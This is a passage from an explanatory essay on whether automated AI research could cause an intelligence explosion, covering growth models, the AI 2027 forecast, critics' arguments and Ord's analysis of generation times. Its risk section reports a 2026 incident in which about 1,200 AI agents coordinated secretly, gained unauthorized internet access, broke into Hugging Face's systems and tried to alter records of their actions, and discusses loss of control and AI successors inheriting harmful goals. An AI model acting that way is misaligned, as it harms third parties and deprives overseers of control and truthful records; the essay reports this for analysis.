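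| Software quality, compared with the start | r ≈ 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 8 times | 10.6 months | 13.5 months | 15.6 months |
| about 1,000 times | 17.7 months | 3 years 9 months | 7 years 7 months |
| about 1 million times | 18.9 months | 7 years 6 months | about 38 years |

With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so progress continues but keeps slowing. The three cases look fairly similar for the first year, so an outside observer might not be able to tell which one was happening.

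Even if r is below 1, a year of very fast progress is possible. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the initial jump has already cut the doubling time to one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. They guess that AI capacity now grows by roughly this much each year from software, chips and spending combined, but in their scenario the systems would already be good enough to replace AI researchers.

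### Better researchers as well as more of them

The condition r > 1 depends on the assumption that research labour rises in proportion to software quality. This is easy to justify when better software only reduces the compute each copy needs, because doubling efficiency allows twice as many copies to run on the same hardware. When better software makes each copy more capable, it's unclear how many extra researchers that is equivalent to, and Chan and colleagues call their assumption "potentially questionable". With their values of λ and β, growth accelerates only if doubling software quality adds at least 65% to the effective workforce.

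Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in a more general form that doesn't assume proportionality. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% improvement in the software speeds up further improvement by more than 1%, counting both the help from better AI researchers and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They point out that automating all AI research doesn't guarantee this, which contradicts Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They also estimate that today's feedback is too weak to meet the condition, though it is getting stronger.

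The proportionality assumption could also be too pessimistic. Chan and colleagues note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, making a system more capable would add more to research than running extra copies of it.

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and interpret them. He expects unlimited coding labour to speed up progress only about 15-fold, because researchers would still have the same chips for experiments and the same judgement about which ones to run. He expects a very fast intelligence explosion to come mostly from better taste, because it would make every experiment more valuable.

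His condition for acceleration is M > β. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research output by 10^M through better taste, while the next tenfold gain requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 10^β. This is Chan and colleagues' equation with M in place of λ. The uncertainty is then about how quickly AI systems improve at choosing experiments.

### How AI 2027 arrives at one year

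Kokotajlo and Lifland originally used a different method for *AI 2027*. They started from a system that does AI researchers' coding better, faster and more cheaply than the best human coder. They then estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, and how much AI would speed them up at each stage. In *Takeoff Forecast* the median estimates are:

| Next milestone | Human researchers alone | Speed-up from AI, from the start to the end of the step | Forecast |
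|---|---|---|---|
| matches the best AI researcher, but faster and cheaper | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | about 4 months |
| vastly better than any AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | about 4 months |
| vastly better than people at every intellectual task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | about 2 months |

The forecasters gave a 15% chance that the first step would take no time, because the coding system might already be good enough. Their median estimate for the whole path is about one year, assuming no increase in training compute. That estimate already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, since human researchers would have to cover the same ground.

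The speed-ups are smaller than the size of the workforce suggests. To reach the factor of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with researchers who work 30 times as fast but share the same chips, so each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. They estimate that this would cut the speed-up to 22% of 30, or about 7. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies that by 3, and making them all as good as the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. They then roughly halve the result, to about 26, because copies of one system would share the same blind spots.

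The forecast is a reasonable way to think about the problem, but its inputs are weak. The figure of 22% extrapolates from two informal polls, one of which had six respondents. The forecast sets aside a speed-up of 417 from another method because it "feels too high". For the last step, the 80% interval for the time human researchers would need runs from 2.4 years to a million years. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% interval for the final milestone runs from June 2027 to after 2100. A note added in December 2025 says the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The one-year figure follows from these guesses and gives little independent reason to accept them.

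AI 2027 describes what such an acceleration might look like inside a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coding system, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI. By June, it makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month, and by September every week. Overall progress speeds up less, because about half of normal progress comes from adding compute, which still grows at the old rate.

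In the AI 2027 scenario, most of the staff at the fictional company OpenBrain can't usefully contribute by June 2027. The AIs often answer a researcher's idea with a report explaining that they tested it three weeks ago and it didn't work. The best researchers still help, and removing all the people would halve the pace of progress. These researchers work longer and longer hours because they know "these are the last few months that their labor matters".

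Some of the forecasters have since changed their dates. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again. When automation arrives is a separate question from how fast progress would be afterwards, although Eth and Davidson think an early arrival makes an explosion more likely, because more of the possible software improvements would remain to be made.

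### What if the chips run out?

The most common objection is that research needs more than researchers. On this argument, if one task takes up 10% of researchers' time and cannot be automated, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this assumes the work stays the same. Suppose an AI ran experiments no faster than people do, but chose them so well that researchers learned five times as much from each one. Progress would be five times as fast, even though each experiment took as long as before.

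This is a good answer to the general argument, but it depends on how much better the choices can get. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible judgement could be at least a thousand times as productive as that of the top human researchers. Their evidence is a small survey of researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which suggested that the best people's choices lead to about three times as much progress as the median researcher's. That is a wide range among people, but the thousandfold estimate is an extrapolation.

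The other version of the objection is that past software progress may have come from the growth in compute, which let researchers run more and larger experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would disappear. This is the main reason Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between about 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both an explosion and a slowdown.

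Proponents also suggest ways around the limited computing power available for experiments. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. With abundant labour, a company could also check every experiment for bugs beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

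Long training runs could also slow the process. Eth and Davidson expect them to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten each run. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it, and that nobody can be confident either way.

### Why its proponents are worried

Many people who make this argument consider the explosion dangerous, although they also expect great benefits, such as medical cures arriving years or decades earlier. Chan and colleagues describe three risks. The first is that society would have less time to adapt. Some defences depend on physical work that AI can't speed up much. For example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

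The 17-month example shows how little warning there might be. After a year, progress is only about 2.7 times as fast as at the start, but five months later it is ten times as fast. Existing regulatory plans might not help much because, as Eth and Davidson point out, most of them track computer chips. In a software-driven explosion, systems could become far more dangerous without anyone buying more chips.

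People would also risk losing control. As they did less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A system with harmful goals could pass those goals on to the successors it helps build. This happens in the scenario *AI 2027*, where one generation of AI supervises the next but can't understand how it thinks.

Chan and colleagues also cite an incident from 2026. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 AI agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter the records of their actions. The incident shows that AI systems can act together against the limits their developers set, though not that they would sabotage their successors. Chan and colleagues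 think that, at the extreme, a loss of control could lead to human extinction.

The remaining risk is that AI could concentrate power in a few people's hands. Courts, rival companies and other states can restrain someone only as long as that person can't vastly outsmart them all. A country with a small lead in AI might turn it into a decisive military advantage, and fear of this could lead its rivals to attack first. A government that used AI to do the work of its officials and soldiers would also need fewer people's cooperation to seize power illegally.

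Chan and colleagues consider all these outcomes uncertain. Rivals might catch up quickly enough to preserve the balance, and AI could speed up safety work. Machines might also surpass people in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before they do so in general, which would leave more time to respond.

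## The argument that progress would stay gradual

People who doubt the singularity make at least three claims, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others. François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, thinks an explosion of capability is impossible. Robin Hanson thinks growth could speed up enormously, but across a whole economy, so no single system would leave everyone else behind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect machine capabilities to keep improving quickly while society changes only as fast as people and organisations can.

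None of these claims implies that anyone's job is safe. A machine could improve steadily until it can do a translator's work, with no intelligence explosion before or after. But how much warning the translator would get depends greatly on which claim is true.

### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that intelligence is situational. A mind is good at the problems that its body and surroundings present, and there is no underlying general ability that a machine could keep increasing. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably function poorly. People also owe most of their abilities to language, schooling and other people's tools, so a machine that rewrote its own code would improve only a small part of what made it capable.

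According to the blog post *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the main objection to Chollet's argument is that it overstates how much intelligence is tied to a particular situation. The human brain is the obvious counterexample. Evolution shaped it for life in small bands of hunters and gatherers, and people have since used much the same brain to do quantum physics and land on the Moon. Chimpanzees raised in human homes learn no physics, so surroundings alone cannot explain these abilities. Yudkowsky also argued against Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

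The counterexample refutes the claim that no mind is much more general than another, but not the milder claim that even a far better mind needs instruments, data and experiments, which may not improve as quickly as the mind does.

Chollet's other argument is about science, which already improves itself because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. The number of researchers has also grown enormously. Yet Chollet argues that the pace of discovery has stayed about steady, because the extra effort goes into overcoming added difficulties, such as coordinating more people. He made a similar point about computers, which he thought were only slightly more useful than they had been in 2012, 2002 or 1992.

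Critics answered that usefulness is a matter of opinion, and that people tend to experience exponential improvement as a series of equal steps. A more basic problem is that the equation Chan and colleagues use also predicts steady progress, whatever the value of r, as long as people do the research and their number grows steadily. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every ten years. Their technology then doubles in quality about every seven years if r is 1.4, and about every fourteen if r is 0.7. Either rate would look steady to a historian, but once software did the research, progress would accelerate with r at 1.4 and slow down with r at 0.7.

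The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called Chollet's certainty "wholly unwarranted". That seems right, since neither argument justifies the word "impossible". *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes Chollet's position more mildly, as the view that constraints or diminishing returns would prevent machines from rapidly getting beyond human understanding and control.

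### Thorstad on the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion is surprisingly thin, without needing to show that one is impossible. According to *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, he breaks the hypothesis into three parts. Artificial agents would have to become able to improve their own intelligence, that intelligence would have to grow at an accelerating rate, and the growth would have to last until machines were vastly more intelligent than people. Anyone defending the hypothesis has to support each part separately.

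Thorstad then examines the best-known arguments, including Chalmers's defense of his proportionality thesis. Chalmers relied partly on the observation that small differences in design ability produce much larger differences in what gets designed. According to Harris's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, Thorstad objects that Chalmers conflates the ability to design with intelligence. A slightly better engineer may build a much better bridge, but the bridge cannot design anything. The observation supports Chalmers's thesis only if the thing designed can itself design, and the large improvement is in that ability.

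Bostrom argued that people, and later machines, would put so much skilled effort into improving AI that large gains in intelligence would follow. Thorstad finds that many of Bostrom's examples plausibly describe how AI could improve rapidly but are not evidence that it will. Other examples restate the conclusion, such as the suggestion that we might be a single software insight away from an intelligence explosion.

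This is a fair complaint about the arguments of 2010 to 2014. It applies less well to the argument from automated research, which puts estimates of λ and β into an equation, though the estimates are too uncertain to show whether r is above or below 1.

A burden of proof is also more useful in a philosophical debate than in a practical decision. Someone who gives the explosion a one-in-ten chance does not expect it but still has good reason to prepare for it. Hanson took this position in a 2011 public debate with Yudkowsky, saying there was a chance that Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to be working on it.

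### Hanson on where innovation comes from

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky and the 2008 blog posts that led up to it. They mostly argued over whether a small project, a "brain in a box in a basement", could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson doubted it because he thinks progress consists mostly of small contributions from a great many people. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this view with mechanical gears leading to steam engines and then to railways. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson adds that citations show the same pattern in every academic field, with no small group of papers accounting for most of the progress.

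Hanson asked what it would take to believe in an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another and plans to keep improving them in private until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He thought one real team had come close to trying this. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But it had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that a large community of builders and users usually supplies the small ones.

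Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Suppose a team improves a tool by 50%. If the tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team gets only 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the team gets 25% better. Copying and pasting saves some typing, but most of the work of writing happens in the brain, which Engelbart could not rewrite. His team also got nearly all its technology from outside. If a team makes 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% gain in its own productivity speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

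A machine that improved its own thinking and did for itself what the rest of the world now does for it would escape both limits. An AI company that automated all its research would get much of the way there in software, but it would still have to buy its chips from others.

Hanson answered that ordinary economies are full of such feedback loops, and that none had ever let one party take over the world. A larger population includes more inventors, and cheaper transport creates larger markets, which can support more specialised industries. Yudkowsky objected that the human brain never changes in these economic models. He asked whether the previous fifty years would have followed the same timetable if the researchers had been running on the latest computer chips. Hanson thought it was far too easy to invent new theories about unfamiliar events, and preferred ideas that economists had already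 tested on familiar ones. Neither persuaded the other, and it is hard to see how either could have, because no economy has yet included researchers who run on chips.

### How far ahead could one project get?

Hanson argued mainly from history, counting three events that made the world economy grow a hundred or more times faster than before: whatever first made humans special, perhaps language, then farming, then industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over new territory, and half from their neighbours copying them. The places where industry began gained a real advantage, but they needed trading partners, and other countries could copy them. Hanson's explanation for the leaders' shrinking advantage is that information leaks more easily than it used to.

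Hanson does not expect slow growth. If another such event made growth a hundred times faster, a world economy that now doubles in about twenty years would double in about ten weeks. But he calls it unlikely that one project would get all the benefit. In his own scenario, engineers copy the brains of particular people into computers. He does not see how the leading project would get much more than a year ahead, and he expects it to need months or years to win regulatory approval and find customers. The leading nation might end up about as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution.

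Yudkowsky thought the arrival of human intelligence was the right precedent. He said the AI projects of 2011 resembled separate species more than trading partners, because each wrote its own code and took little from the others. He and Hanson also disagreed about what a mind contains. Hanson compared the brain to New York City, which is powerful because it has so much in it. He thought a machine in a basement would stay far behind unless it could inherit what people already know. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's basic design is probably simpler than Windows Vista, because the whole human body develops from about 30,000 genes.

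Today's language models make both Yudkowsky and Hanson look partly right. The models' learning algorithms are fairly simple, as Yudkowsky's argument suggested, but they learn much of what people know from an enormous amount of human writing. They are built by companies with thousands of employees and vast data centres, rather than in a basement. Hanson did worse on timing. He told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, an estimate that is now hard to defend.

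His point about leaks is also less reassuring when the race is between AI companies. A company that sells access to its best research system helps its competitors, so it has a reason to keep the system for itself. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. Kapoor and colleagues instead expect highly capable models to stay widely available.

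Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts most of Yudkowsky's argument but expects a slower transition. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him as saying that an intelligence explosion seems very likely and that he agrees with the central thesis of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

### An explosion made of many minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the idea of a single mind lifting itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They still assume that intelligence will become radically more powerful, rather than predicting slow progress, and ask whether society will build the institutions to go with it.

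In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored some of that shared intelligence in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the whole economy, and they conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

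Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other researchers found that these chains often read like a debate among several viewpoints that question and check one another. Developers did not train the models to do this, but the amount of debate increases even when they reward a model only for correct answers. The researchers also deliberately prompted and amplified the debate, and concluded that it causes the models' advantage on hard problems.

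They therefore expect the next explosion to grow "like a city", out of billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents. An agent facing a hard problem can already copy itself, give each copy part of the task and combine the results.

This is a good argument against a single machine improving itself in isolation, but it has little bearing on speed. The argument from automated research involves millions of cooperating copies, and a society of machines could compress years of progress into months just as a single machine could. The main disagreement is over whether humans will remain in the loop. Evans and colleagues write that they will, but support this mainly with history, and for most of that history only humans could do the work. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that people would eventually slow research down, and that companies would "try to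 remove the humans, by all means".

Evans and colleagues also write that the intelligence explosion is "already here", partly because people in every knowledge profession now work alongside AI. This is a much looser meaning than Good's, since a lawyer and a machine may do excellent work together without any machine designing a better one.

### Fast machines and slow institutions

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, and Bommasani, at Stanford, separate what AI can do from what happens as a result. They chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Company leaders who predict a century of progress in a few years take the power seriously but tend to ignore the obstacles. Many defenders of existing professions and rules do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues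 want to take both seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They ask whether testing could be made faster and more efficient, whereas most people either expect superintelligence to do away with trials or treat trials as a fixed limit. The delay is therefore partly a choice, and people could reduce it.

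Kapoor and Narayanan made the longer case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They found that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, organisations adopt new AI methods decades after their invention and still rely mostly on simple statistical models. One reason is that tests can mislead. A tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

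Hospitals would have been right to adopt the sepsis tool slowly because it did not work well, so it is weak evidence of how quickly they would adopt a tool that did. Self-driving cars are better evidence because, according to Kapoor and colleagues, people resist them even though they are safer than human drivers.

Slow adoption has continued alongside very fast gains in capability. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports that almost every company he talks to has a few teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI. The companies have had political infighting and urgent questions about how to coordinate work when three people can do a department's job, but no general boom in productivity. Mollick, a business professor, also notes that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, a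 famous problem about prime numbers. Betting markets had expected a proof in about 2035.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that AI research itself will accelerate explosively. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish tasks whose success is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, from open-ended research, where people have to judge which questions matter and when to give up on an idea. They expect fast progress on checkable tasks but don't think it will lead to a general explosion. Because a mathematical proof can be checked, even an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit their account.

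Their evidence on open-ended work is a small experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI use for each paper. The papers' authors then reviewed the results and clearly rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half their budgets. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, they mostly added caveats.

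Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results, but stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test, and the trend across tests will be more informative than this first result.

Kapoor and Narayanan, like the critics whom Kokotajlo and Lifland answered, point out that any part of research that stays slow would limit overall progress. They present this as one possibility and accept that progress could be dramatic if the remaining obstacles turn out to be easy to remove.

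Their position is therefore less extreme than the claim that even a sudden explosion would change the world slowly. They criticise people who assume that a superintelligent machine would overcome every obstacle, but their evidence comes from systems that are not superintelligent, so it cannot show how well hospitals or courts would hold such a machine back. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking, which the reply's writer admits to sharing. That may explain why people like the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

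A stronger reply is that an AI company does not have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt its systems. It can use a new system in its own research as soon as it is ready, and its staff already know how to use such systems. Slow adoption in hospitals and courts would give doctors and lawyers time to adjust, but it would do little to slow AI progress. Any delay inside the company has to come from the experiments and training runs.

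## How short each round of improvement can become

The growth equation that Chan and colleagues use leaves out the time that experiments and training runs take. There, better software speeds up research as soon as it exists, before anyone has trained, tested or installed anything. Ord's paper on intelligence explosions is largely about this delay. He calls the time it takes for an AI system to help produce a better one the generation time, a term also used for populations in biology and nuclear chain reactions in physics. The generation time determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible.

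### Why smooth equations hide the delay

A smooth equation can often describe a process that moves in steps, if the steps are short. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length, and a smooth curve describes the squeal well enough. AI development also moves in steps, but one step can last for months.

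Suppose each round of AI development takes three months, and a system of quality A can add A² to its quality in one round. If improvement is continuous, then dA/dt = A², with time counted in rounds, and quality that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one round, or three months. If improvement comes only at the end of each round, quality is only 2 after three months. It then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over the next four rounds, and reaches about 10 trillion after a year and a half.

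The smooth version reaches infinity because each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In the stepwise version, gains take effect only at the end of a round. Only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so quality never becomes infinite. This holds however large the gain per round is, unless rounds can become shorter without limit.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, proved a similar result for the equation from Chan and colleagues' 17-month example. They added a fixed delay between improving the software and putting it to work as researchers. Without the delay, the software becomes infinitely good after about 19 months, but any delay prevents this. With a three-month delay, the total number of doublings so far doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run, so software that had doubled 20 times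 by some date would have doubled 40 times about half a year later. The proof does not cover a company that also has a second, instant way of improving its researchers.

### What it takes to reach infinity

Ord's theorem allows the rounds to vary in length. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth round takes and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Growth reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

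The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord names it after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. The second condition means that the total gains eventually pass any level. Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other.

Two of his examples show that this has little to do with how much A grows in each round. In one, the rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after two years and a month it has 620 digits. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so A is finite on every date.

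In the other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter than before, and adds 1/n to A. The rounds take about 100 years and seven months in total, while the gains add up without limit, so A becomes infinite at that point. But A is only about 70 after 50 years and about 517 after a century. People alive at the time would have much more reason to worry about the first example, even though it has no singularity.

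The roboticist Hans Moravec had explored the same borderline. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled knowledge that grows faster as computers get faster. He found that if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential, but if it rises with the square of knowledge, growth reaches infinity. He had expected anything that mild to be tame. In a follow-up, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found an equation in between:

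dx/dt = x·(1 + log x)

Its solution is an exponential of an exponential, which grows enormously but remains finite at any given time. Squaring the factor in brackets restores the singularity.

The threshold also applies to the length of rounds. If machines of the nth generation are n times as fast as the first, the rounds get shorter too slowly for a singularity. If they are n² times as fast and the first round takes two years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 3.3 years. The dividing line is roughly n·log n·log(log n) and so on, which grows only slightly faster than n. Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's arguments assumed that speed doubles every generation, which is well above that line. The harder question is whether real rounds can keep getting shorter forever.

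### Loops that take seconds, and loops that take decades

The shortest improvement loops Ord lists take seconds. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, meaning the instructions and tools around the model, almost as fast as it can write anything. But the model itself stays the same, so he expects the gains to run out quickly.

Improvement loops lasting minutes became popular in March 2026, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a program called autoresearch. An AI agent changes a script for training a model, trains the model for about five minutes and keeps the change if the model scores better. VentureBeat reported that Karpathy's agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run. Fortune (2026) reported that Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, let the program run 37 experiments overnight on a model of his own and got a 19% improvement. Fortune noted how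 close this comes to the feedback loop behind a "hard takeoff". However, the agent doing the research is not the model being improved, so it would be no better at research the next morning.

The maker of the coding tool Cursor trains its model, Composer, on real users' sessions and can produce a new version every five hours. This training adjusts an existing model, and people still supply much of the feedback by using it. Nobody has shown how far a company could improve a model this way before it had to train a new one.

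A round of improvement that requires training a new frontier model from scratch takes months. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, at about nine months, because algorithms and chips improve so quickly that a developer does better to start later than to train for longer. By the same reasoning, developers would probably choose shorter runs if software began to improve much faster.

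Hardware loops take years or decades. According to Epoch AI, every tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. Ord's longest example is designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, and he expects that to take decades. A software-driven explosion would not have to wait for new hardware, so training runs are its main obstacle.

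### Can developers shorten the training run?

As Eth and Davidson suggested, developers could use gains in training efficiency to shorten runs instead of making models more capable. The central guess in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is that software must double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. Developers would need a sixth doubling to halve the training run as well, so acceleration would take about 20% longer.

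That estimate applies if training runs shorten gradually as AI takes over the research. If automation came suddenly, while runs still took about three months, the delay would be much larger. The next table shows how long software would take to become infinitely good in a simple model where research is already automated and software at first doubles roughly once a month. The time depends on how many doublings it takes to make progress twice as fast.

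| Doublings needed to make progress twice as fast | no retraining | first run takes 30 days | first run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The values that Chan and colleagues use imply about 2.6 doublings, which falls between the last two rows. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become shorter or developers can make large gains without retraining. In the model, software still becomes infinitely good because nothing stops training from getting faster. Under Ord's theorem, even a very short minimum length for each round would prevent that. The table is therefore more useful for comparing delays than for predicting dates.

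Adding chips may not shorten a run. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that training runs and experiments consist partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but it takes something like faster chips to shorten each one. Similarly, he says, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

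Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which better tools can raise. If the limit rises as fast as the number of automated researchers, the usual models still hold. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises even more slowly than that, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Copies of one AI system can share code and notes without years of education, so he expects the limit to jump when machines take over the research. He still thinks automation will probably lead to a technological explosion, partly because each AI researcher could also become more intelligent. Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the limit rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to find out when extra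 agents stop helping.

The remaining option is to avoid long training runs. Chan and colleagues suggest improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, as Cursor does on a small scale. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far this could go and that they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress.

### From one exponential to a faster one

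Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. If there is a minimum, he considers it plausible that progress would be exponential at human speed while people do the research. As machines take over, the rounds would get shorter and growth would become super-exponential. Once the rounds can't get much shorter, growth would settle into a new exponential at machine speed, then level off as the system approaches some limit.

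For example, suppose software quality doubles in every round, the first round takes six months and each later one is 10% shorter. Without a minimum round length, infinitely many rounds would fit into five years, and quality would become infinite. With a minimum of one month, the rounds stop getting shorter after four years and two months, when the software is about 130,000 times as good as at the start. From then on its quality doubles every month, and after five years it is about 130 million times as good as at the start.

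The stages depend on which limit is reached first. Forecasters have used two limits on how efficient software can become, and the lower one is 10,000 times its starting efficiency. With that limit, efficiency in this example would level off in less than four years, and the fast exponential growth would never begin.

Ord also objects to the assumption that an explosion ends only at perfect intelligence. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it and could not predict chaotic systems very far ahead. A real system could stop improving much earlier, for example because its training data lack knowledge that people never write down. Two explosions starting from different systems could therefore end at very different levels.

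All of this describes what would happen if an explosion started. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't start one.

### What an infinite score would mean

In these models, A is meant to measure AI's capability, but people disagree on what to measure. Chollet, for instance, has argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new abilities, so a list of the tasks it can already do would not measure it. Many recent models avoid the problem by letting A stand for computing efficiency, which determines how many copies of an AI can run. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion of labour, since the copies need not become more intelligent.

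An AI system's average time between mistakes can become infinite even if the system improves at a steady rate. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 10% of its working hours, and this rate falls by five percentage points a year. It runs for an average of 10 hours between mistakes at the start, 20 hours after a year, and 240 hours a month before the end of the second year. At the end of that year, it stops making mistakes and the average becomes infinite. The time between mistakes therefore has a finite-time singularity, even though the percentage of hours without a mistake rises in a straight line from 90 to 100.

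Physicists call something like this a coordinate singularity. It comes from the way people describe a system and disappears when they describe the system differently. Early descriptions of black holes had one at the edge, and physicists took decades to confirm that nothing infinite happens there.

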